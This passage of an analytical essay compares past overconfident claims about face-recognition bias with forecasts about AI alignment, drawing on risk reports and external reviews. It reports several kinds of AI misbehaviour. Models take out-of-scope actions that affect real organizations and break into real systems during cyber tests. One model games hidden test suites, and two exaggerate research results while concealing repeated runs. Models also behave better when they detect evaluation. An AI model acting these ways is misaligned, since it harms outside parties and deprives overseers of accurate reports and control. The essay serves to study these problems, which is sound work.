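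Anthropic supported this with four lines of evidence. Its experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each made such misalignment "unlikely". Deliberate attempts to produce misaligned models, and the particular training methods used, each made it "somewhat unlikely". Whether these four moderate arguments add up to "very unlikely" depends on how independent they are. For illustration, if the chance starts at 50% and each argument divides the odds by three, four independent arguments would bring it down to about 1%. If all four depended on one assumption, such as that models don't behave differently when tested, they might count as only one argument, and the chance would be 25%.

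### What outside reviewers found in 2026

In October, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, checked that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned Anthropic models was probably low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

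This review is the best available measure of where alignment stands, but it is limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither. The conclusion is also a judgement by three experts and includes no error rate that someone could measure again next year.

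The reason for the low rating matters for any forecast, since a system that is safe because it is weak may stop being safe when it improves. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the abilities models need for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. That month, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

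Anthropic's own rating of the risk from misaligned models has also risen. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". The rating rose from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report. The increase shows that alignment work had not kept the risk constant. It does not necessarily mean that the models were worse aligned, because they had also become more capable.

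The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had real internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The figure comes from one unusual task without those safeguards, so it can't be taken as the rate in everyday use.

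### The argument from bias to alignment

The case for learning about alignment forecasts from the history of error gaps can be set out in four premises.

1. People described bias as a technical problem with a known remedy.
2. Average performance improved faster than the gaps closed.
3. Confident claims went further than the tests supported.
4. Forecasts about alignment share the features that led to this.

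If all four hold, a reader should discount confident forecasts that alignment will be solved. None of the premises is simply true.

The first fits the history of bias fairly well, since the usual remedy was balanced training data. It fits alignment less well. Developers do have favourite methods, such as training on human feedback and interpretability, but when OpenAI announced Superalignment, it said the field still needed scientific breakthroughs. People who admit that the remedy is unknown may still be wrong, but they are not making the same mistake as people who think more photos will be enough.

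The second premise holds for gaps in false matches but not for gaps in false non-matches. The nearest equivalent in alignment is the difference between how a model usually behaves and how it behaves at its worst. A lower average failure rate may not be enough if people use the model much more. If each task has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one in a million tasks is 63%, by the same formula as for searches of a large database. If a new version fails a tenth as often per task but does a hundred times as many tasks, that chance rises to over 99.99%. Copies of one model tend to fail in the same circumstances, so real failures would cluster, which could mean fewer but larger incidents.

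Nobody has repeated the same test on successive models for years, as NIST has with face recognition, so we don't know whether serious failures are becoming rarer per task. For alignment, the second premise therefore still rests on analogy rather than measurement.

The third premise has better evidence. Someone who assigned a 90% probability to each optimistic claim about bias would have been overconfident even under the most lenient scoring. In alignment, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the catastrophic risk from its models automating research as "very low". METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

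In another example, Claude models broke into real computer systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to it. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company told Congress that such incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that statement. Amodei conceded that it could have been handled better. In the separate British test, internet access was deliberate, so a faulty connection can't explain what the model did.

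The first count of these incidents was also too low, even though Anthropic held all the records and wanted to find the incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but overlooked a set of transcripts. The fourth came to light only in August, while staff were collecting records for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

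Still, Anthropic disclosed these errors itself, and METR agreed with its August ratings of low risk. The company's conclusions may have been right even though its arguments for them were too weak. IntelliVision is not a fair comparison, because its advertising contradicted public test results.

The fourth premise needs the most correction. Forecasts about alignment do lack an agreed definition of success, and many come from companies that gain if people believe them. But narrow claims about bias tended to hold up and broad ones tended to fail, whoever made them. "Alignment will be solved" is a very broad claim because it covers every important behaviour of models that don't exist yet. The history of bias therefore counts much more against claims like that than against narrow ones such as "our next model will attempt fewer break-ins on this test".

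### Is alignment too different to compare?

The argument here is about how people judged their own progress, so the conditions of measurement matter more than the technical causes of failure. Misidentifying a face and pursuing the wrong goal are different kinds of failure, with different causes. An error gap can come from hairstyles, lighting or a shortage of photos, and none of these explains how a language model acquires its goals.

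| | Error gaps in face recognition | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Success | No agreed tolerable gap | No agreed definition of "solved" |
| Correct answer | Known identity of the person in the photo | Often a matter of judgement |
| Test material | NIST's photos, which developers never see | Tasks that a model may recognize as tests |
| Publication | NIST publishes results for each algorithm | Developers can often redact the evidence |

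In the last three rows, alignment is harder to measure than bias. A face recognition algorithm processes a NIST photo the same way as any other, but a language model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness was METR's (2026) main disagreement in March with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic listed it as a limitation of its August report.

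If a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, testers would observe a rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the true one. In 1,000 tests, they would expect one case and have a 37% chance of seeing none. More tests of the same kind would make the 0.1% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 1%.

Hidden test material may not stay hidden. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. In another task, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in that set-up, and the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. OpenAI also had to approve the published summary.

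Outsiders' access has improved. METR received extensive private data for its November assessments, and it was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers can't check them the way they can check NIST's error rates.

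One difference between bias and alignment favours optimism about alignment. A company whose AI agent deletes its files or ignores instructions suffers the harm itself and will complain at once, unlike a police force that buys face recognition software. Crovitz made this argument about hallucinations, noting that developers earn money from customers who insist on accuracy. It is a good reason to expect progress on failures that customers can see, but they can't complain about failures they don't notice. Suleyman and Altman had the same incentive and were still too optimistic about when hallucinations would be fixed.

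### More money and better researchers

Alignment also attracts more money and talent than fairness in face recognition ever did. That makes success more likely, but it is hard to say by how much, because developers don't publish comparable figures for spending on alignment. The Superalignment team lasted ten months, even though it had a famous leader and a public promise of computing power.

Money also can't help if a known remedy goes unused, as happened for 26 months with the British police search tool. AI developers have had similar lapses. According to the commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, one of the company's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before anyone there noticed. The filter was a safeguard against misuse, not an alignment method, but alignment methods also have to keep working in the product.

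### Whether AI will do the research

The most serious objection is that the past is a poor guide because AI now does research itself. In 2026 AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics, some of which people had worked on for generations. The engineers who tried to close error gaps in 2018 had no such help. If AI can make similar progress on alignment, a solution could come much sooner than forecasts based on the pace of human research suggest.

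A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so a wrong proof fails however persuasive it sounds, but no program can check whether a model's goals are safe. An AI system that proposes an alignment method has to test it by experiment, and someone then has to judge whether the experiment measured the right thing.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 to invent a training technique, giving each model 3,000 hours of processor time. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method from human researchers that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol got 35% of that method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after Epoch AI allowed for its slower training. That gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5 got no real improvement.

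Both models reported more than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs of a useless method will look about 1.5 points better than average. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats.

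Epoch AI caught this because it had a fixed measure, a human result for comparison, and researchers who read the transcripts. An exaggerated result in alignment research would be harder to catch, since there may be no agreed measure. It would also be more dangerous, because people might rely on the method to control the next model.

The test covered one technique and, at first, two models, so it can't show that AI will fail at alignment research. Two newer models, which probably knew the human method from their training data, did better but still did not match it. This suggests that the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. Owen and Bye also stress that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. The 15% is likely to be surpassed soon, and treating it as a lasting limit would repeat the mistake forecasters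 made about competition mathematics in 2021.

This objection should therefore make a reader less certain about timing in both directions. It weakens any claim that alignment must take decades, but it gives less support to a claim that it will be solved by a particular year, because faster research does not by itself produce a test that shows when the work is done.

### The vendors that succeeded

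Some vendors did succeed, including Microsoft with its gender classifier and Idemia with the new police search algorithm. A fair comparison includes these cases, which support one kind of hopeful forecast.

In each case, someone outside the company had measured a particular failure and could measure it again. Testers can already measure some alignment failures this way, such as how often a model cheats on software tasks, invents a citation or goes beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise. Rates like these could fall quickly once developers work on them, and a forecast that one of them will halve within two years deserves more trust than a forecast about alignment in general.

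The successes also had limits that would matter more for alignment. Microsoft's result held for one set of portraits, and larger gaps appeared on others. If a developer trains away one kind of cheating, a model might stop cheating or might only stop cheating in ways that the test detects. Researchers could try other photos to see whether a face recognition fix held more widely, but trying other tests is a weaker check on a model that may recognize when it is being tested.

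### How far a reader should move

The history of claims about AI bias helps show how far to trust confident announcements, but it contains almost no evidence about how hard alignment is. It should therefore matter more to readers whose optimism about alignment rests on such announcements than to readers whose optimism rests on their view of the technical problem.

A reader might start with a 30% chance that researchers will solve alignment by some date, then hear a leading company say confidently that they will. If companies would say this 90% of the time when it was true and only 10% of the time when it was false, the statement multiplies the odds by nine, and the reader's estimate should rise to 79%. If companies would instead say it 60% of the time when it was false, the odds rise only by half, and the estimate should rise to 39%.

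The failed claims about "zero" bias and "undetectable" differences suggest that sweeping announcements are closer to the second case. We can't calculate the exact ratio from them without knowing how often companies with the same evidence stayed silent. Still, a reader who went to 79% because of the announcement should lower that estimate by perhaps 20 to 40 percentage points, while a reader whose optimism comes from repeated experiments or outside tests should lower theirs by perhaps only a few points.

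The same skepticism applies to sweeping pessimism. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) looked back on the book of the same name a year after its publication. It pointed to AI agents that had escaped OpenAI's controls and broken into other companies' systems that summer. Such incidents support the view that current methods are unreliable, but they are much weaker evidence for the claim in the book's title, which is about superhuman AI. Since nobody has built such AI, another year of survival doesn't count against the forecast either.

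Readers can discount optimistic claims without predicting failure. If the reader in the example ignored the company's statement completely, the chance would return to its starting value of 30%, not fall to zero.
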